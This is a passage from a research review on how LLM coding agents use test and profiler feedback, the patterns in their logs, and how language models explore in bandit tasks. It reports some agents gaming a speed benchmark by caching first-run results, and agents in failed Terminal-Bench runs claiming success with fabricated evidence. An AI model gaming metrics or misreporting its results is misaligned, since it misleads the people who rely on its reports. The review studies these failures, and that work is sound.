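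The gap may also be small because the models remember the fixes. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent seldom wrote the same patch in both conditions (24% of the time for Claude Code and 1% for Codex), which makes word-for-word recall unlikely. But a model can write a new patch that relies on one remembered detail. OpenAI describes a case in which GPT-5.2, the model Codex used here, recalled a parameter from Django's release notes. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the issue did not clearly ask for it.

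They also argue that OpenCode's model finished training before the release of Verified. That is weak protection against contamination, because Verified is a selection from a benchmark released in 2023, when the fixes were already public. OpenCode's results are also little evidence about contamination in the stronger models, since it solved so few tasks under either condition.

Given these limits, the experiment shows only that strong agents could usually fix bugs of this kind without running the project's code. It does not show that they ignore test results, because even an agent that uses feedback perfectly gains nothing from it when it has already found the answer by reading.

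### Tests that agents write themselves

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on whether agents benefit from writing new tests. They studied 5,000 runs on all 500 Verified tasks using mini-SWE-agent, whose standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves the details to the model.

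The six models varied widely in how often they wrote test files, but this had little to do with how many tasks they solved. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at least one test file on 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote one on 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because the models differ in many other ways, Zhi Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four of them and reran each task.

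| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write new test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write new test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

With the instruction, GPT-5.2 wrote test files on 466 tasks where it had written none before, but it solved the same number of tasks overall. It solved 27 tasks that it had failed earlier and failed 27 that it had solved. Each condition had only one run per task, so much of this turnover could be ordinary variation between runs. This is a reason not to read much into the 53 changed outcomes in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

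Both models that Zhi Chen and colleagues discouraged from writing tests did slightly worse. Together they failed 113 tasks they had originally solved and solved 91 they had originally failed. An imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven, so it is weak evidence that the tests had been helping. The confidence intervals include losses of up to about six percentage points for each model, so Chen and colleagues do not claim that the agents work equally well without new tests. Some of the original runs also used older versions of the scaffold, which may have affected the comparison.

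This experiment restricted execution much less than Lin and colleagues' experiment did. An agent without new test files could still run the project's existing tests or short commands. The results therefore concern the value that writing extra test files adds to the other ways of running code.

Agents' tests often fail to catch a wrong patch, possibly because they print values more often than they check them. All five models that wrote enough files to analyse used more statements that print a value than assertions, which raise an error if a condition is false. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 of these print statements and five assertions. A printed value can be useful feedback, but only if the model reads it and notices that it is wrong. The script finishes normally even when the value is wrong, and Lin and colleagues' definition counts that as a passing run.

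Agents ran their new test files more often on tasks they failed (6.5 times on average) than on tasks they solved (4.8 times). Harder tasks probably lead to both more testing and more failures, so this does not show that testing did harm. But some testing seems unnecessary. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, gave agents a tool for keeping an explicit plan. For the stronger models, this mainly removed redundant checks after an edit and lowered cost, with little change in accuracy.

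### When reading is not enough

An agent can often find a wrong condition by reading the code, but it is much harder to tell that way which of several thousand functions uses most of the running time. Lin and colleagues name performance tuning as a task where execution may help more.

*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 as an agent on two benchmarks of slow code from real Python projects, GSO (102 tasks) and SWE-fficiency-Lite (100 tasks). The agent has to speed up a given script without changing the code's behaviour. A task counts as solved if the patch passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the speedup of a human expert's patch.

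PerfAgent uses a profiler, a tool that interrupts a running program many times a second and records which function is active. A model condenses the record into a short summary of where the time goes, which the agent receives before it starts. Each time the agent submits a patch, the system runs the relevant tests, measures the speed, profiles the new code and prompts the agent to improve it further. The agent can submit up to five patches, and the system keeps the fastest one that passes its tests.

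The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, after the removal of patches that cheated. OpenHands is the comparison agent, also with GPT-5.1.

| Method | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, one run | 19.6 | 26 |
| OpenHands, best of five runs | 26.5 | 68 |
| Loop with timing only | 29.4 | 46 |
| Loop with timing and tests | 20.6 | 46 |
| Loop with timing and profiler | 34.4 | 57 |
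| Loop with timing, tests and profiler (PerfAgent) | 39.2 | 74 |

The agents in the last four rows use the same loop and the same limits on cost and submissions, so comparing them shows what the extra feedback adds. Test results and the profiler together raised the score by 28 tasks on SWE-fficiency-Lite, too large a gain to be explained by chance. The gain of ten tasks on GSO is less certain.

Tests alone did not help the agent match the experts. On GSO, they raised the share of correct patches from 91% to 96%, but the share achieving a speedup of at least 1.2 times fell from 68% to 47%. Tests were more useful alongside the profiler, because the agent could then attempt larger changes and learn when they broke something.

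PerfAgent also beat the best of five independent OpenHands runs, even though that best run was picked using the benchmark's hidden results. It cost less too, at $2.88 per task against $11.01 on GSO and $4.25 against $9.91 on SWE-fficiency-Lite. Deng and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from better feedback rather than extra sampling. The comparison only partly supports this, because the two systems use different scaffolds. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, the loop with timing alone did much worse than the best of five. Five independent runs of PerfAgent's own scaffold would be a cleaner baseline.

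In one task, the agent used the profiler to speed up a text-replacement function for arrays in the numerical library NumPy. Its first two patches added shortcuts to the existing code, making it 1.4 and then 2.4 times as fast. The profiler still showed most of the time going into creating a separate object for every array element, which the shortcuts could not avoid. The agent then wrote a dedicated C routine that was 5.6 times as fast as the original. The next profile showed an unnecessary length calculation, and removing it raised the speedup to 5.9 times. OpenHands had stopped after its first shortcut because the code was already faster.

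Access to the profiler alone did not produce such results. When Deng and colleagues only told the agent how to profile and let it decide when to do so, it solved 44% of the tasks on SWE-fficiency-Lite but only 16.7% on GSO, slightly fewer than a single OpenHands run solved on that benchmark. An agent that can run any command may therefore gain little because it does not run the most informative one.

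The model's ability matters too. With versions of Kimi K2, an open model, PerfAgent solved 5.9% of GSO tasks and OpenHands solved 3.9%, a difference of only two tasks. Deng and colleagues report that open models struggled to pick out the relevant facts from the profile and make the changes it suggested.

Feedback can also encourage an agent to cheat. In an early version of the timing-only loop, the system ran each script repeatedly and reported the average time. The agent appeared to match the expert on 62% of SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks, but 18 of its patches were cheats. Most of these stored the result of the first run and returned it in later runs, which lowered the average time without making the calculation faster. When Deng and colleagues timed only the first run, the number of cheating patches fell from 18 to 3. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) likewise warns against using raw speedup as a score,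 because some large gains come from shortcuts specific to the benchmark.

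## What the logs of coding agents show

Lin and colleagues compared success rates with and without test execution, but this comparison gives little evidence of what an agent does with a test result. Logs record every command and its output, so researchers can count how often an agent repeats a failed command, revises a patch, checks its work or gives up. They can then compare successful runs with failed ones.

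As the first section noted, a log doesn't show whether a result caused the next action. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) adds that a log doesn't show what evidence the agent trusted. Comparing successful and failed runs doesn't solve this problem. If failed runs contain more repetition, the repetition may have caused the failures, or harder tasks may have caused both the repetition and the failures.

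### How to count repetition

Badertdinov and Golubev analysed 143,209 runs by 125 agent configurations (combinations of a model, a scaffold and settings) on SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from recent issues in open-source projects. Two of their measures concern wasted effort. The first, consecutive repeated failures, counts each failed action that has the same command and files as the failed action just before it. The second, the unproductive tail, counts the actions after the last productive one, which is either a successful edit to a non-test file or a passing test. A short invented run shows how they work:

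| Step | Action | Result | Effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run test A | Fails | None |
| 2 | Run test A | Fails | One repeated failure |
| 3 | Read a source file | Succeeds | None |
| 4 | Edit the source file | Succeeds | Last productive action |
| 5 | Run test A | Fails | Tail of one |
| 6 | Run the whole test suite | Fails | Tail of two |
| 7 | Read the source file | Succeeds | Tail of three |

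Step 5 does not count as a repeated failure because other actions separate it from step 2. An agent could alternate between useless edits and the same failing test for an entire run and still score zero on the first measure. The tail can overstate unproductive work, since it includes any careful checking after the last edit unless a passing test follows.

Badertdinov and Golubev's parser, which labels actions by fixed rules, may also make mistakes. They checked it on 500 single actions, and it chose the same action type as the consensus of six language models 82.4% of the time. They note that this check did not validate measures built from sequences of actions, such as the two above.

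The amount of repetition found in an agent's logs can depend on how repetition is defined. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, ran SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on 30 Python bugs with two models and searched the same logs for repetition in several ways. The table shows how many times each method found it.

| What counts as repetition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-Coder-Plus |
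|---|---|---|
| Two identical calls in a row | 3 | 0 |
| A recurring sequence of tool names | 3 | 4 |
| A stretch of actions similar to another stretch | 36 | 19 |

After each of the three identical calls, the agent immediately did something else. For both models, however, the same pattern returned later in the run after just over 60% of the similar stretches. Some of this repetition is ordinary debugging, which alternates between editing and testing. Xindi Yang and colleagues reviewed one run by hand and judged six of its eight flagged stretches to be real problems.

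### Failed runs and hard tasks

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on SWE-bench and found that failed runs were longer than successful ones and varied more in length. In 72% to 81% of the failed runs, the agent still found the right files. On one issue in the code checker Pylint, an agent called Prometheus correctly worked out that the program was filtering files too late, but then kept gathering context until it hit a limit and never wrote a patch. Majgaonkar and colleagues conclude that agents need a way to abandon unproductive loops.

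But a run's length is a poor sign that the agent is stuck in a loop. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. The paper also compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. In that comparison the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed runs.

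The reversal arises because every agent takes more steps on harder tasks and also fails them more often. If an agent always takes 20 steps on easy tasks and 60 on hard ones, and fails more of the hard ones, its failures will be longer on average even though success and failure take equally long on any given task.

The second comparison is also flawed, because the agents that solve a contested task tend to be the stronger ones, and some of them may habitually take more steps. A cleaner test would compare successful and failed runs of the same agent on the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task. Badertdinov and Golubev had five runs per agent on many tasks but used them to compare agents with each other.

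Two SWE-agent runs on a Django bug show why what an agent does matters more than how many steps it takes. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and succeeded in 37 actions. With GPT-4, the agent found the right file but produced 28 syntax errors in 36 actions and never ran the project's tests.

Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent a larger share of their steps on validation (0.50). An agent's habits barely changed with the complexity of the task. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on both simple and complex tasks, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands waited nine or ten steps. The correlations therefore mostly reflect differences between strong and weak models, and they don't show that an agent would solve more tasks by waiting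 longer or validating more. One agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no validation. When Zhi Chen and colleagues changed how often agents wrote test files, in the experiment described in the previous section, success rates hardly changed.

### What agents do with a result

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), Bouzenia and Pradel labelled 120 runs by hand, 40 from each of three agents. They recorded whether each action repeated the one before it, for example by rerunning a test on unchanged code, and whether each result influenced the next action. The table gives percentages of the labelled pairs.

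| Agent | Repeated actions, successful runs | Repeated actions, failed runs | Results with no influence, successful runs | Results with no influence, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| OpenHands | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0 | 7.3 | 21.7 | 27.2 |

For all three agents, failed runs contained more repetition and more ignored results than successful ones. But the figures for successful runs come from only about ten runs per agent. AutoCodeRover's runs were so short that its figure of zero is based on only about 40 pairs of actions. Bouzenia and Pradel did not control for task difficulty, and they say their correlations do not establish causes.

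Even in failed runs, RepairAgent and OpenHands responded to about 94% of results in some way, but a response can still make poor use of the information. RepairAgent, which ran on GPT-3.5, often wrote that it needed a new fix because the previous one had failed, without saying why it had failed. Such a response uses only the fact of failure, which a placebo would also have conveyed.

RepairAgent rarely misinterpreted results, and the rate was similar in successful runs (4.0%) and failed ones (3.3%).

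### Recovery after an error

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied longer stretches of behaviour in newer models, using 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line. The runs covered three scaffolds and seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model drafted the labels, and human annotators checked and finalised them.

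Errors were common in successful runs too, and agents recovered from at least one in 71% of these runs. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed attempts lasted a median of 12.

Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs. The agent responded to at least one such signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. The 92% presumably covers only runs that received a signal. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether an error is visible than on whether the agent acts on it.

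This is the largest difference in any of these studies, but the measurement method probably exaggerates it. Annotators identified the point of no return in hindsight, as the step after which the run never recovered. Half of the failed runs had passed that point by about step 12, while the median first visible sign of error came at about step 16. Agents in many failed runs therefore had little or nothing to respond to before the cut-off, while successful runs had no cut-off.

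In one such run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder, but the command failed without printing anything, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared 21 steps later, when the version-control program Git reported that the folder the agent was working in was not a repository.

In another run, the agent had the feedback but misinterpreted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran a command to create a folder and then call `sudo`, a program for running commands as an administrator. The command returned an error message that `sudo` did not exist. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder and set up the files elsewhere. But the shell would have tried to run `sudo` only if the first step had succeeded, so the message was evidence that the folder existed.

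Zhao and colleagues attribute 30.7% of decisive errors to false assumptions, 24.0% to missing knowledge, 4.4% to misread output and 4.1% to ignored evidence. They count the `sudo` case as a false assumption, so the last two figures understate how often agents misuse feedback.

Once a run had passed the point of no return, exact or near repetition was not the costliest behaviour:

| Main activity after the point of no return | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps |
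|---|---|---|
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% |
| Checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% |
| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% |
| Giving up quickly | 18% | 4% |

An agent that repairs the wrong problem is responding to feedback and may try something new each time, but it has trouble diagnosing the fault, as did the models that Olausson and colleagues tested in 2023. These errors are also much easier to see after a run than during it. Zhao and colleagues gave another model only the opening parts of 600 of the runs, half of which had failed, cut off at various points. The model identified at most 28.8% of the cases that could no longer be recovered.

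### Different workflows, equal success

Coding agents can succeed about equally often while working in different ways, which suggests that no particular way of working is necessary for success. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of configurations. Each pair shared a scaffold, and their solve rates differed by at most one percentage point. All 60 pairs differed clearly on at least two of six workflow measures, and 58 differed on at least three. Chance does not explain this result, because when the researchers split the runs of a single configuration into two halves, the halves differed on three or more measures less than 1% of the time.

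Agents with equal solve rates may solve different tasks, and they can also behave very differently on tasks that both always solve. On one such task, Claude Opus 5 averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, compared with 15.0 and 3.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of test runs is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent depends on the results.

Badertdinov and Golubev also compared runs of one agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, at different reasoning-effort settings. Because the model, scaffold and 110 tasks stayed the same, this comparison is closer to an experiment than the other comparisons of logs.

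| Average per run | Low effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 54.4 |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 27.1 |
| Test runs | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Unproductive tail | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Runs that inspected their own changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 66.8% |

More than half of the extra actions went into exploring and reading code, including the agent's own changes, while the number of test runs barely changed. The tail did not grow, although the 95% confidence interval for the change (−5.6 to +2.5 actions) allows for a modest increase. The comparison covers only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the additional checking solved more tasks.

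### Has repetition declined?

Immediate, exact repetition seems uncommon in recent agents. In Bouzenia and Pradel's sample, OpenHands repeated an action about once every three runs. In the logs of Xindi Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so three times in 30 runs and Qwen3-Coder-Plus never did. This suggests a decline, but the tasks and scaffolds differ, and Bouzenia and Pradel also counted actions that reworded an earlier one. The scaffold or task may matter as much as the model's age, since RepairAgent repeated itself about nine times as often as OpenHands in the same study.

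Broader kinds of repetition clearly persist. They dominated the end of 15% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, and Xindi Yang and colleagues found many similar stretches of actions in the logs of both their models. No study here applies one measure of repetition to old and new models on the same tasks. Badertdinov and Golubev have the data for this, but their comparison of model generations leaves out repeated failures. It does show that the number of actions fell from 24.4 for GPT-5.4 to 12.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 both took about 47. An agent has fewer chances to repeat itself in a shorter run, but it can also shorten its log by putting several commands into one action.

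The logs cannot show whether agents repeat themselves because they anchor on earlier attempts or because they lack better ideas. Xindi Yang and colleagues tested whether interrupting the repetition helps. Their software checked for repetition and similar problems during a run and, when it found one, added a reminder to the next result. In the 30-task trial, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 21 tasks without reminders and 21 or 22 with them, depending on the detection method. Qwen3-Coder-Plus solved 19 without them and 17 or 18 with them.

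A larger experiment with 1,350 runs on 90 tasks had a similar result. Agents meaningfully changed their approach after 62% to 91% of the justified warnings about longer detours, but the number of bugs they fixed stayed close to the baseline. Repetition may therefore be more a symptom of being stuck than a cause of it, since an agent that leaves a loop still has to work out what is wrong with the code.

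## Bandit tests of exploration

In a bandit task, the experimenter knows which arm is best, so the logs show whether an agent should have tried something else, which is rarely clear from a coding agent's logs. In 2024 tests, GPT-4, given a plain prompt, gave up on the best arm in more than half of its runs. Researchers later studied whether the model explored too little or misread the record of its past rewards.

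### How a greedy policy gets stuck

In a Bernoulli bandit, every pull of an arm pays either 1 or 0. Arm a pays 1 with a fixed probability μ(a), which the player does not know. The usual measure of failure is regret, the expected reward that the player loses by not choosing the best arm in every round. Over T rounds with choices a₁ to a_T,

regret = T μ* − E[μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)],

where μ* is the best arm's average reward.

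The most common test has five arms. The best arm gives an average reward of 0.6 and the other four give 0.4, so each pull of a worse arm adds 0.2 to the regret. Over 500 rounds, a player that never chooses the best arm has a regret of 100, and one that picks at random has a regret of 80 on average.

Suppose the greedy policy starts by pulling each arm once. The best arm gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. Both happen with probability 0.4 × 0.87, or about 0.35. The best arm then has an average of 0, and any arm that has given a reward of 1 keeps an average above 0 however often it fails afterwards, so the greedy policy never returns to the best arm.

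The policy can also abandon the best arm after a few more unlucky pulls. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 48% of 1,000 simulated runs of 100 rounds each, the policy never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) reports that earlier work proved such failures still happen with substantial probability even when the policy starts with many pulls of each arm.

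Two standard algorithms avoid the trap by allowing for how little they know about an arm. UCB (short for "upper confidence bound") gives each arm the score

average reward + √(C/n),

where n is the number of times it has pulled the arm and C sets the weight of exploration. It then picks the arm with the highest score. With C at 1, an arm that paid 0 on its only pull scores 1, and an arm that paid 1 on its only pull scores 2. UCB chooses the second arm next, but if that arm then pays 0 twice, its score drops to 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91, and UCB tries the other arms again.

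The other algorithm is Thompson sampling, which makes a random draw for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw, as in the repair rule of Tang and colleagues. Here each arm's draw comes from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number of 1s) and 1 + (number of 0s). After one pull each, an arm that returned 0 gets a higher draw than an arm that returned 1 one time in six, so an unlucky first pull does not rule an arm out.

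With either algorithm, regret on this task grows only in proportion to log T, whereas it grows in proportion to T in a greedy run stuck on a wrong arm.

### GPT-4 and the choice of prompt

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as players. In each round, the prompt described the task and the results so far, and the model chose an arm. The researchers varied five features of the prompt:

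- whether the arms were buttons to press or advertisements to show to users
- whether the prompt hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation
- whether it listed every past choice and reward, or summarised them as the number of pulls and the average reward of each arm
- whether it asked for a single arm or for a probability for each arm
- whether it asked the model to reason in words before answering (chain of thought)

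These choices give 2⁵ = 32 prompt designs, which the researchers combined with temperatures of 0 and 1. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much to run as GPT-3.5, so they tested GPT-4 on only ten representative combinations.

Total reward over 100 rounds depends too much on luck to show whether a player explores. With the basic prompt (buttons, no hint, a raw list and no reasoning), GPT-4's median reward was higher than that of either UCB or Thompson sampling, although half of its runs had stopped choosing the best arm. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for two kinds of failure. They counted a suffix failure when the player never chose the best arm in the second half of the run. In a uniform-like failure, the player kept choosing all the arms about equally often and never settled on the better ones. They detected this by multiplying the least-chosen arm's share of the rounds by the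 number of arms, which gives 1 for perfectly even choices.

The table shows results for the five-armed task. Each GPT-4 row covers only ten runs.

| Player | Runs with a suffix failure | Rounds in which it chose an arm with the best average so far | Evenness of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy | 48% | 100% | 0.05 |
| UCB | 2% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% | 0.03 |
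| GPT-4, basic prompt with hint | 70% | 59% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with summary | 60% | 99% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt asking for probabilities | 0% | 45% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 93% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning, with a reminder to reason | 0% | 69% | 0.33 |

Only the combination in the last row avoided both kinds of failure. It needed the reminder at the end of the prompt because GPT-4 did not reliably write out its reasoning without one. Asking for probabilities prevented suffix failures, but GPT-4 then spread its choices too evenly. In longer runs of 200 rounds, its choices did not become more concentrated, and it earned much less than the standard algorithms. No prompt worked for GPT-3.5 or Llama 2.

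The main results held in larger runs. GPT-4 with the basic prompt had suffix failures in more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds each. With the successful prompt, it had them in 3% of 40 runs of 200 rounds each.

The prompt counted as successful because it explored about as much as Thompson sampling, not because it got more reward. On a scale where 0 means always choosing a worse arm and 1 means always choosing the best, its median reward over 200 rounds was 0.54, compared with 0.59 for Thompson sampling and 0.60 for the greedy policy. The greedy policy's median looks good because it doesn't reflect the runs that got stuck, which would fall further behind in a longer game.

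A greedy player can look like a good explorer on easier bandits. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested four arms, one with an average reward of 0.75 and the others with 0.25, and GPT-4 did well with most prompts. On that task, a greedy policy gets stuck on a worse arm after the first round of pulls only about 14% of the time.

The SmartPlay benchmark compared language models with human players on a two-armed bandit whose arms differed by 0.6 in average reward. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, GPT-4 quickly settled on the better arm. But if the arms give a reward with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, unlucky first pulls leave a greedy policy stuck on the worse arm only 4% of the time. Good play on this task is therefore little evidence that GPT-4 explores, whether or not it is compared with human play.

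### Exploring or reading the history

A bandit player has to tally each arm's results from the history, then weigh the arm's average reward against the uncertainty of that average. The summary in the successful prompt gave GPT-4 the tallies. Better arithmetic would fix a failure caused only by miscounting, but a model that fails even when given the correct averages is exploring badly.

GPT-4's results suggest that it had both problems. Given a summary but no hint and no request for reasoning, it chose an arm with the best average in 99% of rounds. It could evidently read the summary, but it followed the greedy policy and failed in the way that policy usually does. Given the raw list, it chose such an arm in only about half of the rounds but often stayed on a single arm for long stretches, so it neither followed the greedy policy nor explored well.

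The direct evidence that GPT-4 needed the summary is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the summary in the successful prompt with a raw list, suffix failures rose from one run in 40 (3%) to five in 40 (12%). A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in five. The raw list also produced a higher median reward, 0.65 compared with 0.54.

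*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su et al., 2024) provides stronger evidence from a larger set of experiments. Its 16 bandit tasks have 5 or 20 arms and either 0-or-1 or continuous rewards. Google's Gemma and Gemini 1.5 models received the history as a raw list, a summary, or a summary that also included the two terms of UCB's score for each arm. The table gives each player's win rate, the percentage of its comparisons with other models and methods in which it earned significantly more reward over 30 runs.

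| History in the prompt | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw list | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 |
| Summary | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| Summary with UCB's terms | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 |

UCB itself had a win rate of 90.6%. The summary helped both Gemini models but not the smaller Gemma model, so part of the Gemini models' difficulty was reading the raw list.

The last row is more revealing about exploration. A model with UCB's two terms in the prompt could have matched the algorithm by adding two numbers for each arm and choosing the arm with the largest sum, but neither Gemini model came close. By round 1,000 of the tasks with 0-or-1 rewards, UCB had chosen the best arm in 65.0% of rounds, and its share had risen steadily since the start. Flash had chosen it in 10.7% of rounds with the summary and 16.8% with UCB's terms, and neither figure had risen by more than three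 percentage points since round 100. Flash also pulled its least-chosen arm very few times from early on. Since UCB's terms had already been computed for it, Flash's remaining failure was in using them to choose an arm.

Models have a harder time reading the history in a contextual bandit, where the best arm depends on information that changes from round to round. Nie and colleagues had the models recommend films to users with different tastes. When the history was a raw list, Flash never significantly outperformed another player, and Pro did so in 7.1% of comparisons. When software estimated each film's appeal to the current user and added an exploration bonus, the win rate rose to 46.4% for Flash and 64.3% for Pro. A version of UCB for contextual bandits reached 96.4%.

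### What reasoning models changed

To test separately whether models can read a reward history, Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, gave a model a raw history of pulls for five arms and asked it to name the arm with the highest average reward. They generated 100 tasks for each length of history. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse when the history was longer and when the top two averages were closer together. A revised version of the paper added GPT-5 models, and GPT-5-mini answered every task correctly.

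This result rules out one explanation for failure on simple bandits, at least for newer models. But GPT-5-mini was instructed to exploit, so the experiment does not show whether it would explore when left to decide for itself. A model that always picks the arm with the highest average is following the greedy policy, which stops choosing the best arm in nearly half of the runs on the standard five-armed task.

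Even the reading problem remains in harder tasks. Harris and Slivkins also tested models on contextual bandits, in which numbers on a screen determined how much each button paid. With two numbers and two buttons, the GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but none outperformed a simple linear regression. The rewards were linear in the numbers shown, so regression was close to the best possible method.

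They then described each situation in words, such as the animals and objects in a room, and made the rewards non-linear. The regression was now the wrong kind of model for the data, but it still identified the best action about 70% of the time. It clearly outperformed GPT-5.2, even when GPT-5.2 received a condensed history.

Running code helped on some tasks and not on others. On the linear task, GPT-4 with a Python interpreter outperformed GPT-5.2 without one, though the experiment cost about $70 and took over six hours, compared with a few dollars and less than five minutes without the interpreter. On the worded task, GPT-4o with an interpreter did worse than every other set-up. Harris and Slivkins suggest that the model still has to choose a suitable analysis method and carry it out correctly. Similarly, Deng and colleagues found that coding agents gained much more when the system ran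 a profiler for them than when they were given instructions for running it themselves.

### Good first suggestions

In the tasks above, the names of the arms carry little or no useful information. Harris and Slivkins also tested models on problems with informative names and too many arms to try them all. The model suggested a few candidates before seeing any rewards, and UCB then chose among them for 1,000 rounds. This design separates proposing options from learning which one is best.

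For film recommendations, a language model picked 10 candidates from 1,682 titles for each of 943 users. Mistral 7B's candidates averaged 735 points out of a possible 1,000 and Qwen 2.5's averaged 672, compared with 570 for randomly chosen films. With 19 candidates, the two models scored 675 and 678, compared with 617 for one random film from each of the 19 genres.

In another task, GPT-4o read the abstract of a scientific paper and suggested titles. The reward was the similarity in meaning between a suggestion and the paper's real title, on a scale up to 1. In six areas of physics, five suggestions scored between 0.68 and 0.83, while a retrieval method that picked the closest titles from other papers scored between 0.39 and 0.52. The retrieval method was at a disadvantage because it could only offer titles written for other papers. But GPT-4o could not have remembered the real titles, because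 the papers all appeared after its training data ended.

Harris and Slivkins conclude that language models are useful for exploring large sets of meaningful options, but the results for the title task support a narrower claim. A single suggestion earned between 0.63 and 0.81 in the same six areas, and increasing the number to five added at most 0.10. Most of the benefit came from a good first guess, which draws on what the model already knew. The experiment also did not test whether feedback improves a model's later suggestions, because the model never received the rewards.

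### Teaching exploration or adding it from outside

A model that does not explore unprompted may learn to explore from examples. Nie and colleagues recorded UCB's choices on bandit problems and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict the algorithm's next choice from the raw history. Flash's win rate rose from 27.7% to 65.6%, higher than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro's with any form of history. The tests used different reward probabilities from the recordings, so Flash could not have succeeded by memorising which arms were good.

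Some of the skill carried over to harder tasks. After training only on recordings from an easy five-armed task, Flash had a win rate of 48.4% on a hard task with 20 arms, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model with a summary. Putting five of UCB's runs in the prompt as examples, without training, raised Flash's win rate on the full set of tasks to 50.2% but lowered Pro's from 60.0% with a summary alone to 56.4%.

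Nie and colleagues also fitted a curve to each player's regret. One term of the curve grows like a power of log T, and the other, βT, grows in proportion to T. A good explorer should have β near zero. The fine-tuned Flash model did, and Pro came close when it was given a summary or UCB's terms. The Gemma models' regret kept growing in proportion to T under nearly every method.

These results show that a language model can carry out an exploration rule from a raw history once it has learned one. However, Flash learned to imitate UCB on bandits and was also tested on bandits. A later section covers work that uses reinforcement learning to correct greedy choices, including that of Schmied and colleagues in 2025.

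Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adds randomness to its choices. The simplest way is to raise the temperature, but temperature acts on single tokens, and an agent needs variety in its actions. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) point out in *DORA Explorer* that the commands "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word but have quite different results. A high temperature may produce two differently worded commands that do the same thing, or one that the environment rejects. Resampling code has the same weakness, since two programs can look different but use the same wrong algorithm.

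Their method, DORA, asks the model for a list of possible actions in one response. It scores each action by how probable the model finds its tokens on average, with a penalty if some tokens are much less probable than others. It then picks an action at random, with probability proportional to

exp(λ × score).

At λ = 0, all actions are equally likely. As λ rises, probability concentrates on the action with the highest score. In the bandit test, a fixed schedule raised λ from 0 to 40 during the run.

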